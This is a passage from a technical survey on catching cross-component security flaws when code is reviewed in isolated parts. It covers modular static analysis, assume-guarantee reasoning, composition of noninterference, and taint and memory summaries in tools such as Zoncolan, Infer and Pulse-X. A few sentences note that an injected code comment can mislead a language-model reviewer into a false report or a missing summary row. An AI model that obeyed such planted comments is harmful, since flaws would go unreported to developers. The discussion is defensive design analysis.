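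Sijwali and colleagues also tested parts of the fixes separately. For 1,162 crashes, they identified a single change inside a function that stopped the crash on its own. In 62% of these, the change was in a different function from the crash. Reviewing whole files instead of single functions therefore seems to help only a little, lowering the share of fixes that fall outside the reviewed code from 62% to 50%, although the two figures cover different sets of crashes and the 50% figure considers the whole fix.

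The 62% is also far above the 24.3% from the 2024 study, even though both compare where the code was fixed with where it failed. This is probably partly because Sijwali and colleagues put the failure wherever the error detector reported it, often deep inside a copying function, while the 2024 study would put it at the call to that function. The result also depends on which flaws are studied. In about 44% of the 43 vulnerabilities in *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* (2020), the developers' fix was not at the location of the crash. That count includes fixes elsewhere in the same function, so at most about 44% of the fixes were in a different function.

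A fix in a different file from the crash doesn't prove that someone reviewing one file at a time would miss the flaw. The reviewer of PJSIP's faulty check might notice the forgotten header without seeing the copy. Developers may also put a fix where it is convenient rather than where the mistake is. Two raters examined a sample of the tested changes, and one judged that 68% were at the actual defect, while the other judged that 92% were. Conversely, even when the fix and the crash are in the same file, the flaw can depend on another file that lets the bad input through.

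Security flaws in web applications can cross files too. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 108 vulnerabilities from 20 web applications. In 62 of them, the attacker's data passed through more than one file before reaching a dangerous operation. This was true of 25 of the 32 vulnerabilities in Go programs but 10 of the 30 in JavaScript and TypeScript, so how much a reviewer can judge from a single file may depend on how programmers in each language organise their code. These numbers describe a test set, not how often such flaws occur in the real world. The researchers, who work for a company that sells a code-checking tool, planted some of the flaws with AI help and took others from deliberately vulnerable programs.

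*DREA* (2026) describes CVE-2021-43781, a vulnerability in software for managing drafts of records. The function that publishes a draft first checks whether the user has permission to publish, but it doesn't specify which draft the user wants to publish. The check therefore determines only whether the user may publish in general, and the default policy, in another file, lets anyone do so. A reviewer who can't see that file could easily take the check as proof that the code is safe.

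There is no known comparable count for modules or packages, though one may exist. Sijwali and colleagues provide indirect evidence about larger components. When a program crashes, the error report lists the functions that were still running, each waiting for the next one to finish. In 21% of 1,763 crashes, the fix changed none of the files containing those functions. Also counting the files involved in reserving or releasing the memory in question lowers the share to 14%.

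So in roughly one crash out of seven, a reviewer who had all of those files would still have lacked the one that needed the fix. A module might do better or worse, because it could include the missing file but leave out others on the list.

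## When do checks of the parts guarantee something about the whole?

A reviewer who lacks the file that needs the fix can still help catch the flaw by reporting something more useful than a verdict. Program analysts have worked on what to report since the 1970s, because many programs are too large for a precise tool to analyse in one piece. Cousot and Cousot describe the main methods in *Modular Static Program Analysis*. In each, a tool does some of its work on the parts separately, then combines the results into one that is still sound.

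### How the results depend on each other

One of their examples is a loop:

```
x = 1
while x < 1000:
    x = x + 1
```

An interval analysis records the lowest and highest value that `x` can have at each point in the program. The ranges at the start and end of the loop depend on each other, so the tool starts with empty ranges and recalculates them all until they stop changing. It finds that `x` is between 1 and 1000 whenever the program tests the loop's condition, and exactly 1000 when the loop finishes. A result that further recalculation doesn't change is called a fixpoint.

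For a program with *n* parts, Cousot and Cousot write the dependence between results as equations:

```
Y  = F(Y, X1, ..., Xn)
Xi = Fi(Y, X1, ..., Xn)      for i = 1, ..., n
```

`Xi` is what the analysis concludes about part *i*, and `Y` is what it concludes about the whole program, such as the possible values of data that all the parts share. `Fi` is the calculation that produces `Xi` from the code of part *i* and the conclusions about everything else. `F` does the same for `Y`. But `Xi` depends on the results for all the other parts, which someone analysing part *i* alone doesn't have.

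In the program from the first section, A accepts up to 250 bytes, B adds 8 and C has room for 256. The parts share no data, so `Y` is not needed. If `XA` and `XB` are the ranges of lengths that A and B pass on, the equations are:

```
XA = [0, 250]
XB = XA + 8 = [8, 258]
C is safe only if XB lies within [0, 256]
```

A whole-program analysis solves these together and finds the overflow, because 258 is more than 256. A tool could also analyse A first, use the result to analyse B, and then use that result to analyse C. This works because the dependence runs in one direction. If parts depend on each other in a circle, a tool that analyses parts in order usually has to treat the circle as one part, which may be the entire program.

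### Why bare verdicts are not enough

Suppose instead that three isolated reviewers can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and the combining step rejects the program if any answer is "unsafe". This arrangement can't judge the example correctly, however skilled the reviewers are.

Comparing the flawed program with two safe variants shows why. In one, A's limit is 248 bytes instead of 250, so the longest message with its header exactly fills the buffer. In the other, A's limit is still 250 bytes, but C's buffer is 512.

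Accepting the first variant requires "safe" verdicts for B and for C with its 256-byte buffer. Accepting the second requires a "safe" verdict for A with its 250-byte limit. But the flawed program consists of these same three components. Each reviewer sees the same code as before and has no reason to answer differently, so the combining step accepts the program despite its overflow. The review can avoid this only by rejecting one of the safe variants or by letting the reviewers report more than a verdict.

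### Simplifying first, or assuming the worst

One method is to simplify each part's equations separately and then solve all the simplified equations together. For example, C's equations might reduce to "overflows if the input is longer than 256 bytes". Because the final analysis has the necessary context, it neither misses the overflow nor rejects the corrected program. However, Cousot and Cousot report that simplification often shrinks the equations only by a constant factor, and they blame this for the method's failure to scale to very large programs. The method also provides little isolation, because the final step must still analyze a simplified version of the whole program.

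Worst-case analysis is fully separate. The tool analyses each part as if it knew nothing about the rest:

```
Ri = fixpoint of Fi(⊤, ⊤, ..., Xi, ..., ⊤)
```

`Ri` is the result for part *i*, and the symbol ⊤, pronounced "top", means that anything is possible. The reviewer of C must then allow for input of any length, so it reports a possible overflow, which catches the flaw. But if the developers correct A's limit to 248 bytes, the reviewer of C will raise the same alarm, now falsely, because C's code is unchanged and the reviewer still has no information about A.

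Worst-case analysis is fast, because a tool can analyse all the parts at the same time and needs to reanalyse only those that change. But Cousot and Cousot judge it "often too imprecise". A worst-case reviewer would have to flag about 91% of the safe functions that Risse and colleagues tested.

Developers can avoid some of these alarms by making each part check its own input. If C rejected input longer than 256 bytes, a worst-case reviewer could clear C without knowing anything about A or B. But this adds code, and some checks need information that the part doesn't have.

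### Stated interfaces

A less pessimistic method is to write down what each part may assume about the others, then check that the others live up to it. In the notation of Cousot and Cousot, `Ii` is the stated guarantee for part *i* and `J` is a stated assumption about the program as a whole:

```
Ri = fixpoint of Fi(J, I1, ..., Xi, ..., In)
check that Ri ⊑ Ii      for every i
```

The analysis of part *i* uses the statements about the other parts in place of their code. The symbol ⊑ means "is at least as specific as", so the check confirms that everything part *i* can do is within its stated guarantee. A similar check compares `J` with the result for the whole program. Programmers use a simple version of this method whenever a language requires them to declare, for example, that a function takes a number and returns text.

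For the example, the statements can be worked out backwards from C's buffer. C needs at most 256 bytes, so B must receive at most 248:

| Component | Its reviewer may assume | It must guarantee | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nothing | Passes on at most 248 bytes | Fails, because A passes on up to 250 |
| B | Input of at most 248 bytes | Passes on at most 256 bytes | Passes |
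| C | Input of at most 256 bytes | Stays within its buffer | Passes |

The failed check is between A and B, although the program crashes in C. After the correction, all three checks pass and there is no false alarm.

No choice of numbers in the interfaces would hide the flaw. Let *a* be the stated limit on what A passes to B, and *b* the stated limit on what B passes to C. The three checks require 250 ≤ *a*, *a* + 8 ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ 256. Together these would mean that 258 ≤ 256, so at least one check must fail, though an attacker who wrote the interfaces could choose which one.

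A badly chosen interface can still cause a false alarm. For the corrected program, only *a* = 248 and *b* = 256 pass all the checks. If a cautious developer wrote 240 for *a*, A would fail its check even though the program is safe.

Writing good interfaces by hand is a lot of work. Ideally, a part's assumptions are as weak as possible and its guarantee as strong as possible, so that nobody analysing another part needs to see its code. Cousot and Cousot point out that tools can generate some interfaces automatically. A backward analysis computes what must be true of the input for a part to avoid an error, as with the 256 and 248 above, and a forward analysis computes what the part can guarantee.

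### Relations between input and output

Both limits in the table depend on C's buffer, so a different buffer would require a new interface for B. A more reusable method describes how a part's output relates to its input, for any input. Cousot and Cousot call this symbolic relational analysis, because the tool gives each unknown outside value a name and fills in the actual value later.

They demonstrate it on a procedure that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. The variable `n` is the number of discs to move, and `a`, `b` and `c` are the numbers of discs on the pegs. With `n0`, `a0`, `b0` and `c0` for the values at the start, the tool derives this relation for the values at the end:

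```
n = n0 ≥ 1,   a = a0 − n0,   b = b0 + n0,   c = c0
```

The first peg loses `n0` discs, the second gains them and the third ends as it began. The tool derives this without being given the number of discs. When another part of the program calls the procedure with all `n` discs on the first peg, substituting those values shows that the first peg ends up empty and the second has all `n`. The tool also infers that `n0` must be at least 1, since otherwise the procedure would never finish.

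The example program needs only three short statements:

```
A:  output ≤ 250
B:  output = input + 8
C:  overflows if input > 256
```

Substituting each component's statement into the next shows that C can receive up to 258 bytes, and that messages of 249 or 250 bytes cause the overflow. If A's limit is 248, C receives at most 256 bytes and the program passes the combined check. The reviewer of B didn't need to know anything about A or C, and the statement about B remains correct if either of them changes.

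The false alarm would return if B's reviewer could report only a range of lengths. Since the reviewer doesn't know the length of the input, it would have to report "8 bytes or more", and the combining step could then put no upper limit on what C receives. Cousot and Cousot make the same point about numerical analyses that track each value separately, which they say amount to worst-case analysis when used on separate parts without help from the user.

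Relations take more computation than ranges, so Cousot and Cousot suggest using precise relational analysis on small parts and a simpler analysis to combine the results. The method also becomes difficult when the analysis can't determine which parts call each other. In many languages, the function that a call runs can depend on values known only at run time, so the tool has to postpone working out the effect of an unknown call or allow for every function it might run. Several industrial tools nevertheless rely on stored descriptions of this kind, as the next section describes.

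### Repeating the separate analysis

The methods can be combined. A tool might first make a quick, rough pass over the whole program to find out which parts can affect the same data, then analyse each part precisely. Cousot and Cousot also describe a way to improve a worst-case analysis by repeating it:

```
Xi(k+1) = fixpoint of Fi(Y(k), X1(k), ..., Xi, ..., Xn(k))
```

Here *k* counts the rounds. The tool begins with no information about any part, and in each round it analyses every part using the other parts' results from the round before. For the corrected program, with A's limit at 248 bytes, three rounds are enough:

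| Round | A passes on | B passes on | C must allow for | Result for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 248 bytes | 8 bytes or more | Any length | False alarm |
| 2 | 0 to 248 bytes | 8 to 256 bytes | 8 bytes or more | False alarm |
| 3 | 0 to 248 bytes | 8 to 256 bytes | 8 to 256 bytes | Safe |

For the flawed program, C's reviewer would have to allow for 258 bytes in the third round, so the alarm would remain. The tool can stop after any round without missing a flaw, and the only downside of stopping early is more false alarms. Each round carries information across one more boundary, so a suspected flaw that involves a longer chain of components takes more rounds to resolve.

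### What the guarantee depends on

Reviewing components in isolation therefore need not cause missed vulnerabilities. A reviewer that can't see the neighbouring code can allow for everything that code might do and accept the resulting false alarms. More detailed information about the neighbouring code then removes false alarms without causing misses, as long as the information is true.

The argument shows only that dividing the program causes no additional misses. It assumes that each reviewer checks its own component correctly, which language models don't do reliably, and an injected instruction can make them worse. No interface protects against the false report of 240 bytes in the second section, because the comment fooled the same reviewer that should have found that A broke its guarantee.

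The guarantee also depends on the reviewers knowing every way in which the components can affect each other. Cousot and Cousot mention that a Pascal program can modify a variable at a point where the variable isn't visible. If the interface between two components covers message lengths but one component can also overwrite the other's memory, all the checks can pass while the program is unsafe. A sound analysis has to rule out such effects or assume that they can happen.

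Finally, the property being checked must be precise enough to work backwards from, such as "C never writes past the end of its buffer" rather than "the program has no vulnerabilities." For the draft-publishing flaw from the previous section, a reviewer could derive the missing requirement only if someone had first written down who should be able to publish what.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Researchers who verify systems with many interacting processes use a similar method, called assume-guarantee reasoning. They often combine it with model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system, so researchers have a strong incentive to check the parts separately.

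Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write ⟨E⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the statement that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption E also satisfies property P. The simplest rule for two components, M and N, is:

```
⟨E⟩ M ⟨P⟩             M satisfies P wherever E is true
⟨true⟩ N ⟨E⟩          N makes E true, with no assumptions
------------------
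⟨true⟩ M ‖ N ⟨P⟩      M and N together satisfy P
```

Gheorghiu, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, in *Refining Interface Alphabets for Compositional Verification*, apply the rule to two clients that share a resource, such as a printer, which a server assigns to one client at a time. M is the pair of clients, N is the server, and P requires that the two clients never hold the resource at the same time. A suitable assumption E is that after the server grants the resource to one client, it does not grant it again until that client releases it. One check shows that the clients satisfy P if the server satisfies E, and another shows that the server satisfies E.

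The clients and server exchange eight kinds of message, but this assumption mentions only four: a grant and a cancellation for each client. Suppose it also couldn't mention cancellations by client 2. If client 2 received the resource and gave it up, and client 1 then received it, the record would show only two grants in a row, which looks like a violation. Gheorghiu and colleagues show that leaving out messages can produce such false alarms, but when the method reports that the property is true, it is true.

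People used to have to find the assumption by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this with an algorithm that generates a candidate assumption and tests it against both components. If M can violate P even when the assumption is true, the assumption is too weak, so the algorithm strengthens it. If N can violate the assumption, the algorithm replays the violating sequence of events on M. If M then violates P, the combined system has a real flaw. Otherwise the assumption was stricter than necessary, and the algorithm relaxes it.

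### Circular assumptions

In the rule above, N has to satisfy E without any assumptions of its own, but real components often rely on each other. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (2000) observe in *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning* that a component of a hardware design often meets its requirements only in the right context.

Suppose a web application has a page handler and a database layer, and neither checks whether a user may read a record. Each component's reviewer reports that the component is safe if the other one does the check. Both reports are correct. But if the step that combines them treats each component's safety as confirmation of the other report's assumption, it approves an application that lets any user read any record.

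Some circular arguments are valid, however. *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* has an example with two processes that share two numbers, *a* and *b*. One process changes only *a*, and the other changes only *b*. Each must leave its own number alone while the other number is larger. The analysis of the process that changes *a* assumes that *b* stays the same while *a* is larger, and the analysis of the other process makes the matching assumption about *a*. Roughly, the proof has three steps:

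```
Ea and La imply Ma
Eb and Lb imply Mb
Ma and Mb imply Ea and Eb
```

`La` and `Lb` are the detailed designs of the two processes, `Ma` and `Mb` are what each should achieve, and `Ea` and `Eb` are the assumptions. The conclusion is that the two designs together achieve both `Ma` and `Mb`.

This reasoning is valid here, even though it looks just like the mistake in the web application. The processes act in steps, and each one keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption has been true. Neither can be the first to break its guarantee, because the other would have had to break its own earlier. In the web application, each component's safety depends on the other's for the same request, so there is no earlier step to rely on.

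A combining step that can't verify such an argument could reject circular assumptions. It would accept a conditional report only if the report's chain of assumptions ended with components whose guarantees hold unconditionally. That would catch the missing permission check, but it would also reject some safe programs.

### Does dividing a check save work?

Even when dividing a check is sound, it doesn't always take less computation. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested this on a set of systems and properties by trying every way of dividing each system in two. They used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, and generated the assumptions automatically. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks, such as customers at a petrol station.

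The divided check could handle larger systems than a check of the whole in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh and colleagues call these results discouraging.

Păsăreanu and colleagues, who include Cobleigh, describe earlier results on two of the systems more favourably: for most of the 13 properties studied, the divided check beat the check of the whole and needed only a trivial assumption. The two accounts are compatible, since a method can save work at one size without being able to handle much larger systems. For their own tests, Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose some of the harder properties and used an improved method that keeps the assumptions small. These are their results for the largest systems:

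| System | Parts checked separately | Whole checked at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petrol station, 5 customers | 47 seconds, 5 MB | 0.8 seconds, 6 MB |
| Graphical interface, 5 display modules, property 1 | 7 seconds, 8 MB | 1.2 seconds, 13 MB |
| Graphical interface, 5 display modules, property 2 | Unfinished after 30 minutes | 1.5 seconds, 16 MB |
| Mars rover software, 5 users | 35 seconds, 19 MB | 28 seconds, 14 MB |
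| Mars rover software, 6 users | 92 seconds, 47 MB | Ran out of memory |

They ran 16 such comparisons, including smaller versions of these systems. Checking the whole system was faster in 15 of them and failed in the other. Failures like this are why people divide checks, since the computation needed to check a whole system can rise suddenly as the system grows. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, report more encouraging evidence from two case studies. Their method finds a separate fact about each component that stays true as the system runs, and it was more efficient than a method that looks for one such fact about the whole system.

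These results are weak evidence about how much work AI review takes, because a language model reads code and doesn't explore every state, and saving work isn't the reason for isolating AI reviewers. The large variation in the size of the assumptions is more relevant. In the first rover test, the final method needed an assumption with at most 6 states, compared with 40 for the earlier method. For the second property of the graphical interface, the assumption reached 114 states before the tool ran out of time. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, likewise found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified versions of the components. If a component depends on its neighbour in a complicated way, an accurate description of the neighbour may be nearly as long as the neighbour's code.

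### Secure parts that leak together

So far, the property has been one that a single run of the program can violate. If the program writes past the end of a buffer, a recording of that one run proves it. Such properties carry over from the parts to the whole for a simple reason. Păsăreanu and colleagues define the runs of a combined system as follows, where *t* is a sequence of events:

```
t is a run of M ‖ N  if and only if
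    the events in t that involve M form a run of M, and
    the events in t that involve N form a run of N
```

So combining M with N never makes M do anything it couldn't already do in some surroundings. It can only rule out runs of M that need events N doesn't provide. If every possible run of M is safe, every run that remains is safe too.

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a definition of confidentiality called noninterference, which requires that what a public observer sees does not depend on secret inputs. If a program's inputs fully determine its output, this means that changing only the secret inputs never changes the public output.

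Some systems can behave in several ways on the same inputs, for instance because of random choices. A common version of the definition for these systems, called generalized noninterference, is:

```
for every run t and every possible sequence h of secret inputs,
there is a run t' that has the secret inputs h
and the same public events as t
```

The observer then can't rule out any secret input, because any of them could have produced what the observer sees. No single run can violate this property, since the property requires other runs to exist. Combining two components can remove those other runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later named properties of whole sets of runs "hyperproperties".

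In 1988, Daryl McCullough published an example of two components that satisfy generalized noninterference separately but not together. In a simplified version, two machines, M and N, each send and receive secret messages, and each can send extra ones at random. When a public stop signal arrives, each machine publicly displays whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

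Each machine is secure on its own. If M displays "odd", an observer can't tell whether M received an odd or an even number of secret messages, because M could have sent one more or one fewer to produce the same display.

Once connected, M and N send all their messages to each other, and M also receives secret messages from a user. If the user sends one message, M sends two to N, and N sends one to M, then M has counted four messages and displays "even", while N has counted three and displays "odd".

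Both machines count every message that passes between them, so their totals differ only by the number of messages from the user. The displays match exactly when the user sent an even number of messages, so the observer learns something about the secret input. The random messages no longer hide it, because each one changes both totals.

The feedback from N to M is essential. If N sent its random messages somewhere else, they would change N's total but not M's, and the comparison would reveal nothing about the user.

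A worst-case analysis of generalized noninterference doesn't solve this problem, so the reviewers of M and N have to check a different property. Even if they each correctly concluded that their machine satisfies generalized noninterference whatever secret messages it receives, the combined system would still leak.

### Conditions that survive combination

McCullough proposed a stricter condition, called restrictiveness, and proved that it carries over to combined systems. Roughly, a secret input must not change what public behaviour can follow, even if a public input arrives immediately afterwards. N fails this condition because a secret message that arrives just before the stop signal changes N's total, and N has no time to send a random message that would hide the change.

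John McLean studied several such conditions in 1994. One of them, separability, requires that every possible sequence of secret events can occur with every possible sequence of public events. A separable component behaves like two unconnected machines, one secret and one public. Connecting two such components joins secret to secret and public to public, so the combined system is also separable. But separability forbids even harmless connections, such as a secret log that records public requests.

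McLean also found that generalized noninterference still holds when one system feeds into another but can fail when there is feedback. Aris Zakinthinos and Stewart Lee then analysed why feedback causes the failure and when it is safe. In 2002, Heiko Mantel combined many of the known results in one framework, which also gives extra conditions under which weaker properties hold for the combined system.

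McCullough's machines are artificial, and most programs don't send random messages to hide their secrets. However, in 2014 Willard Rafnsson and Andrei Sabelfeld showed that a form of noninterference enforced by several practical tools can also fail when programs run side by side. This form ignores what an observer might learn from a program that stops making progress. A small example shows how that can go wrong:

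```
P(secret):  if secret is 1, loop forever
            otherwise print 0

Q(secret):  if secret is 0, loop forever
            otherwise print 1
```

P alone either prints 0 or prints nothing. The tools accept P because someone who sees no output can't be sure whether it is stuck or just slow. They accept Q for the same reason. But if P and Q run side by side with the same secret, one or the other always prints the secret.

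Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that a stricter form of noninterference, which assumes an observer can see when a program gets stuck, does carry over from the components to the combined program. A reviewer that applied it to each component in isolation would flag both P and Q. That could be a false alarm if the program contained only one of them and the developers were willing to tolerate what it leaks by getting stuck.

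## What must a summary record for separate reviewers to catch a cross-component flaw?

The combining step could find the overflow from the statement "output = input + 8" without reading B's code. Program analysts call such a statement a procedure summary ("procedure" is another word for a function). Sharir and Pnueli's *Two Approaches to Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis* (1978) treats each procedure as a mathematical function from what is known before a call to what is known after it. A tool can work out this function once and reuse it wherever the program calls the procedure.

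The function is hard to write out in full. If 20 facts might each be true or false before the call, a full table has over a million rows. *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv, 1995) presents a compact form that is exact for a large class of properties. Its main example is finding variables that a program may use before giving them a value. Taint analysis, which tracks whether data an attacker controls can reach a sensitive operation, works in much the same way.

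### Building a taint summary

This program lets a visitor to a website delete one of their reports:

```
P(request):        name = request.file
                   path = Q("reports/", name)
                   R(path)

Q(folder, name):   return folder + name

R(path):           delete the file at path
```

If the visitor asks for "../accounts", where ".." means the folder above, the program deletes a file outside the reports folder. Someone who reviewed only P would see calls to two procedures without seeing the code inside them. Q's reviewer would see two pieces of text joined together, and R's reviewer would see a deletion but couldn't tell whether an earlier procedure had checked the path.

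A taint analysis can start with Q and test one input at a time. If `folder` or `name` alone is tainted, meaning that an attacker controls it, the text that Q returns is tainted too. If neither is, the text is clean. In R, a tainted `path` means that an attacker can influence which file the program deletes.

The tool then analyses P. The variable `name` comes directly from the visitor's request, so it is tainted whoever calls P. Q's summary shows that a tainted `name` makes the returned path tainted, and R's summary shows that a tainted path reaches the deletion. The tool has now found the flaw, and it can add a row for P without rereading the other two procedures:

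| Procedure | What must be tainted beforehand | What is tainted as a result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q | `folder` | The returned text |
| Q | `name` | The returned text |
| R | `path` | The choice of file to delete |
| P | Nothing | The choice of file to delete |

If the developers change Q to reject any name that contains "..", and the tool recognises this check, Q's second row and P's only row disappear. R's summary stays the same.

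Testing one input at a time is enough because taint is distributive, meaning that several tainted inputs together have no effect beyond what each has alone. With *D* facts, a summary therefore needs at most (*D* + 1)² links between a fact before the call and a fact after it, or 441 links for 20 facts. The extra 1 covers results that need nothing to be true beforehand. Reps and colleagues proved that combining two such summaries produces another with the same size limit, so summaries don't keep growing as procedures call each other.

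Summaries also prevent one kind of false alarm. Suppose another part of the program calls Q with two fixed pieces of text. A tool that follows every path through the code might trace tainted text from P into Q and back out to the other caller, which can't happen when the program runs. Reps and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that makes this mistake. On a parser for the C language, the simpler method reported 127 possible uses of variables that had no value, and theirs reported 11. On three other programs, their method reported only about 1% to 10% fewer.

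### Taint summaries for 100 million lines

Facebook built Zoncolan to do this kind of analysis on its website's code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* gives the example of a page for adding someone to a group. The page builds a web address from a member's ID. An attacker who supplied "../../users/delete_user/" as the ID could redirect the form so that submitting it deleted the user's account. This is the same kind of flaw as the one in P, Q and R, and it also passes through several procedures.

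Zoncolan first works out which procedures can call which others, then analyses many of them in parallel and combines their summaries. If procedures call each other in a circle, it repeats their analysis until it finds no new flows of data. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reported in 2019 that Zoncolan can process over 100 million lines in under 30 minutes on one 24-core server. It detected 43.3% of Facebook's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders did.

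Facebook knew of only about 11 vulnerabilities that Zoncolan had a rule for but missed, and this count includes only those that someone found in another way. People found more than half of the severe bugs by other means, presumably in large part because Zoncolan had no rule for them. The figures are good evidence that separate analysis can find flaws that cross procedures. They don't show how many more an analysis of the whole program at once would have found, because Facebook didn't run one for comparison.

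Zoncolan computes each summary from what the code does, so a comment in the code can't make it leave out a row. That is the main advantage of computing summaries with a program instead of having a model write them, since a model might follow instructions in a comment.

### Working out what a procedure needs

The relevant facts are harder to list in advance for memory errors. A procedure might require a valid address, a list of any length, or two lists that share no memory. *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2011) describes a way for a tool to infer these requirements from the procedure itself, without examining its callers.

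One of their examples is a procedure `p(y)` that creates a list `x` and then calls `foo(x, y)`. The summary of `foo` requires `x` and `y` to be lists in separate memory. When the tool reaches the call, it knows that `x` is a list but knows nothing about `y`. It then has to fill in the question mark:

```
x is a list  *  ?   ⊢   x is a list  *  y is a list
```

`*` means "and, in separate memory", and `⊢` means that the left side implies the right. The missing assumption is "`y` is a list", so the tool records that callers of `p` must ensure this. Reasoning backwards to a missing assumption is called abduction.

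Bi-abduction solves for two unknowns at once:

```
what is known * what is missing   ⊢   what the call needs * what is left over
```

Suppose the procedure also creates a separate list `z` before it calls `foo`. The call doesn't need `z`, so the tool can conclude that `z` is unchanged afterwards. This keeps summaries short, because the summary of `foo` has to describe only the memory that `foo` uses.

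The method involves some guesswork. For a loop that releases the cells of a list one by one, the tool would infer that the loop needs one cell, then two, then three, without end, so it stops and guesses that the loop needs a list of any length. A second analysis checks these guesses and discards any that fail. Calcagno and colleagues ran their prototype on programs of up to three million lines. It couldn't summarize every procedure, but a failure on one didn't prevent useful results for others.

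Infer, the Facebook tool whose bug reports an earlier section counted, combines bi-abduction with a version of the 1995 method. Facebook illustrates it with a bug in the Android app of DuckDuckGo, a search engine. One procedure looks up a news feed in a database and returns null, a reference that points to nothing, if there is no match. A second procedure reads the web address of whatever feed it receives. A third calls the first and hands the result to the second. In simplified form, these are the summaries Infer used:

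| Procedure | What it needs | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up a feed | A valid database | Either null or a valid feed |
| Open a feed | A valid feed | Not relevant here |

From these two rows, Infer found that the third procedure could pass null to the second and crash the app. A reviewer who saw only the lookup would have no reason to object to it returning null when nothing matches, and a procedure that opens a feed would normally expect to be given one.

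Infer found the OpenSSL null dereference from the earlier section in the same way. The trace has 61 steps, and 36 of them are inside the call that returns null. The null comes from a procedure four calls down that fails to get the time. Infer can show these steps because its summaries also store information about the path through the code. A summary of only what each procedure needs and what it results in would be enough to detect the bug, but a developer would have little idea where to look.

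Clang Static Analyzer, which could follow calls within a file but apparently not between files, missed the bug. Infer took about 22 minutes to analyse all of OpenSSL on one processor. After the developers' fix, Infer updated the results in 41 seconds because most of the summaries were still valid.

### Errors in every context and errors in some

A tool that analyses procedures separately needs a rule for deciding which errors to report at once and which to keep until it knows more about the callers. Nearly every procedure has some input that would break it. For example, a procedure that opens a feed will crash if it receives null, but that alone is hardly worth reporting.

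*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) requires each result that a summary lists to be one the procedure can really reach. The rule comes from incorrectness logic, which Peter O'Hearn proposed in 2019. Incorrectness logic proves that some run of a program goes wrong, whereas ordinary program logics prove that no run does. The resulting analysis may miss errors but should raise no false alarms, which is the reverse of a sound analysis.

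An error is manifest if it can occur in every calling context, and latent if it occurs only in some. A latent error is a conditional report, such as "this crashes if the caller passes null". This pair of procedures from the paper, slightly simplified, contains both kinds:

```
foo():       x = the address of a new memory cell
             store null in that cell
             set(x, 1)

set(y, v):   z = the contents of the cell at y
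             write v to the address z
```

The tool, called Pulse-X, summarises `set` without knowing who calls it:

| Before the call to `set` | Result |
| --- | --- |
| `y` is null | Error |
| The program has already released the cell at `y` | Error |
| The cell at `y` contains null | Error |
| The cell at `y` contains an address the program has released | Error |
| The cell at `y` contains a valid address | `set` writes `v` there |

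All four errors are latent, so Pulse-X reports none of them yet. When it analyses `foo`, only the third row matches, because `foo` has just stored null in the cell. `foo` takes no input that could prevent this, so the error in `foo` is manifest and Pulse-X reports it.

Le and colleagues proved that if a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, either the program never reaches that procedure or some run of the program ends in an error. A reviewer can therefore report a manifest error with confidence after seeing only one procedure and the summaries of the procedures it calls. The proof assumes that the tool models the program accurately, which isn't always true.

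Each summary must also describe the procedure that the program actually calls. Pulse-X reported a null dereference in OpenSSL after a call to `app_malloc`, a procedure that requests memory. A maintainer replied that the report was a false alarm, because `app_malloc` stops the program if no memory is available. But OpenSSL contained two procedures with that name, and the one in Pulse-X's trace returned null. The maintainer then agreed that the bug was real and changed that procedure to stop the program as well. After the change, Pulse-X no longer reported an error in the caller, which nobody had edited. An AI reviewer given a summary of `app_malloc` that didn't specify which of the two it described could have made the same mistake as the maintainer.

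On a 2015 version of OpenSSL, Pulse-X's reporting rule narrowed 306 possible errors to 26 reports. The developers had since fixed 19 of those 26 (73%), compared with 39 of the 80 issues that Infer reported (49%). On a 2021 version, Pulse-X found 15 new bugs that the maintainers accepted. Le and colleagues described Pulse-X as an academic tool, but Meta has since deployed it, according to *Under approximation for Scalable Bug Detection*, from the 2024 POPL programming-languages conference.

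The rule also hid some real bugs. Most of the 280 errors that Pulse-X withheld seem to have been harmless, but they included five null dereferences that Infer had reported in 2015 and the developers had fixed. It makes sense not to show latent errors to a developer straight away, but isolated reviewers would need to pass all of theirs to the combining step, because any one could be half of a cross-component flaw.

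Pulse-X makes an exception for memory leaks and reports latent ones immediately. Le and colleagues argue that the caller is very rarely to blame for a leak, even though it may avoid the path that leaks. The developers later fixed 7 of the 14 latent leaks that Pulse-X reported in the 2015 version. So the right rule for conditional reports depends on the kind of flaw, particularly on which component should prevent it.

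### One property at a time

Each of these summaries leaves out nearly everything about its procedure. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* explains that a taint summary may record that a procedure returns user-controlled text when it receives such text, but discard the text's value. Omitting these details keeps the summaries small enough to combine, but it also limits what reviewers can learn from them.

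In the earlier example, B puts an 8-byte header in front of a message. Its taint summary would be "the output is tainted if the input is", which is correct but would be the same with an 80-byte header or no header. Combining the taint summaries of A, B and C therefore shows that an attacker's data reaches C's buffer, but not whether the data fits.

Infer's memory summaries might not have helped either. In *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (2015), Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues wrote that Infer analysed memory accurately but was weak on arithmetic and array bounds, which this overflow depends on. By their account, Microsoft's Clousot handled arithmetic and array bounds precisely but relied on strong assumptions about when two names refer to the same object.

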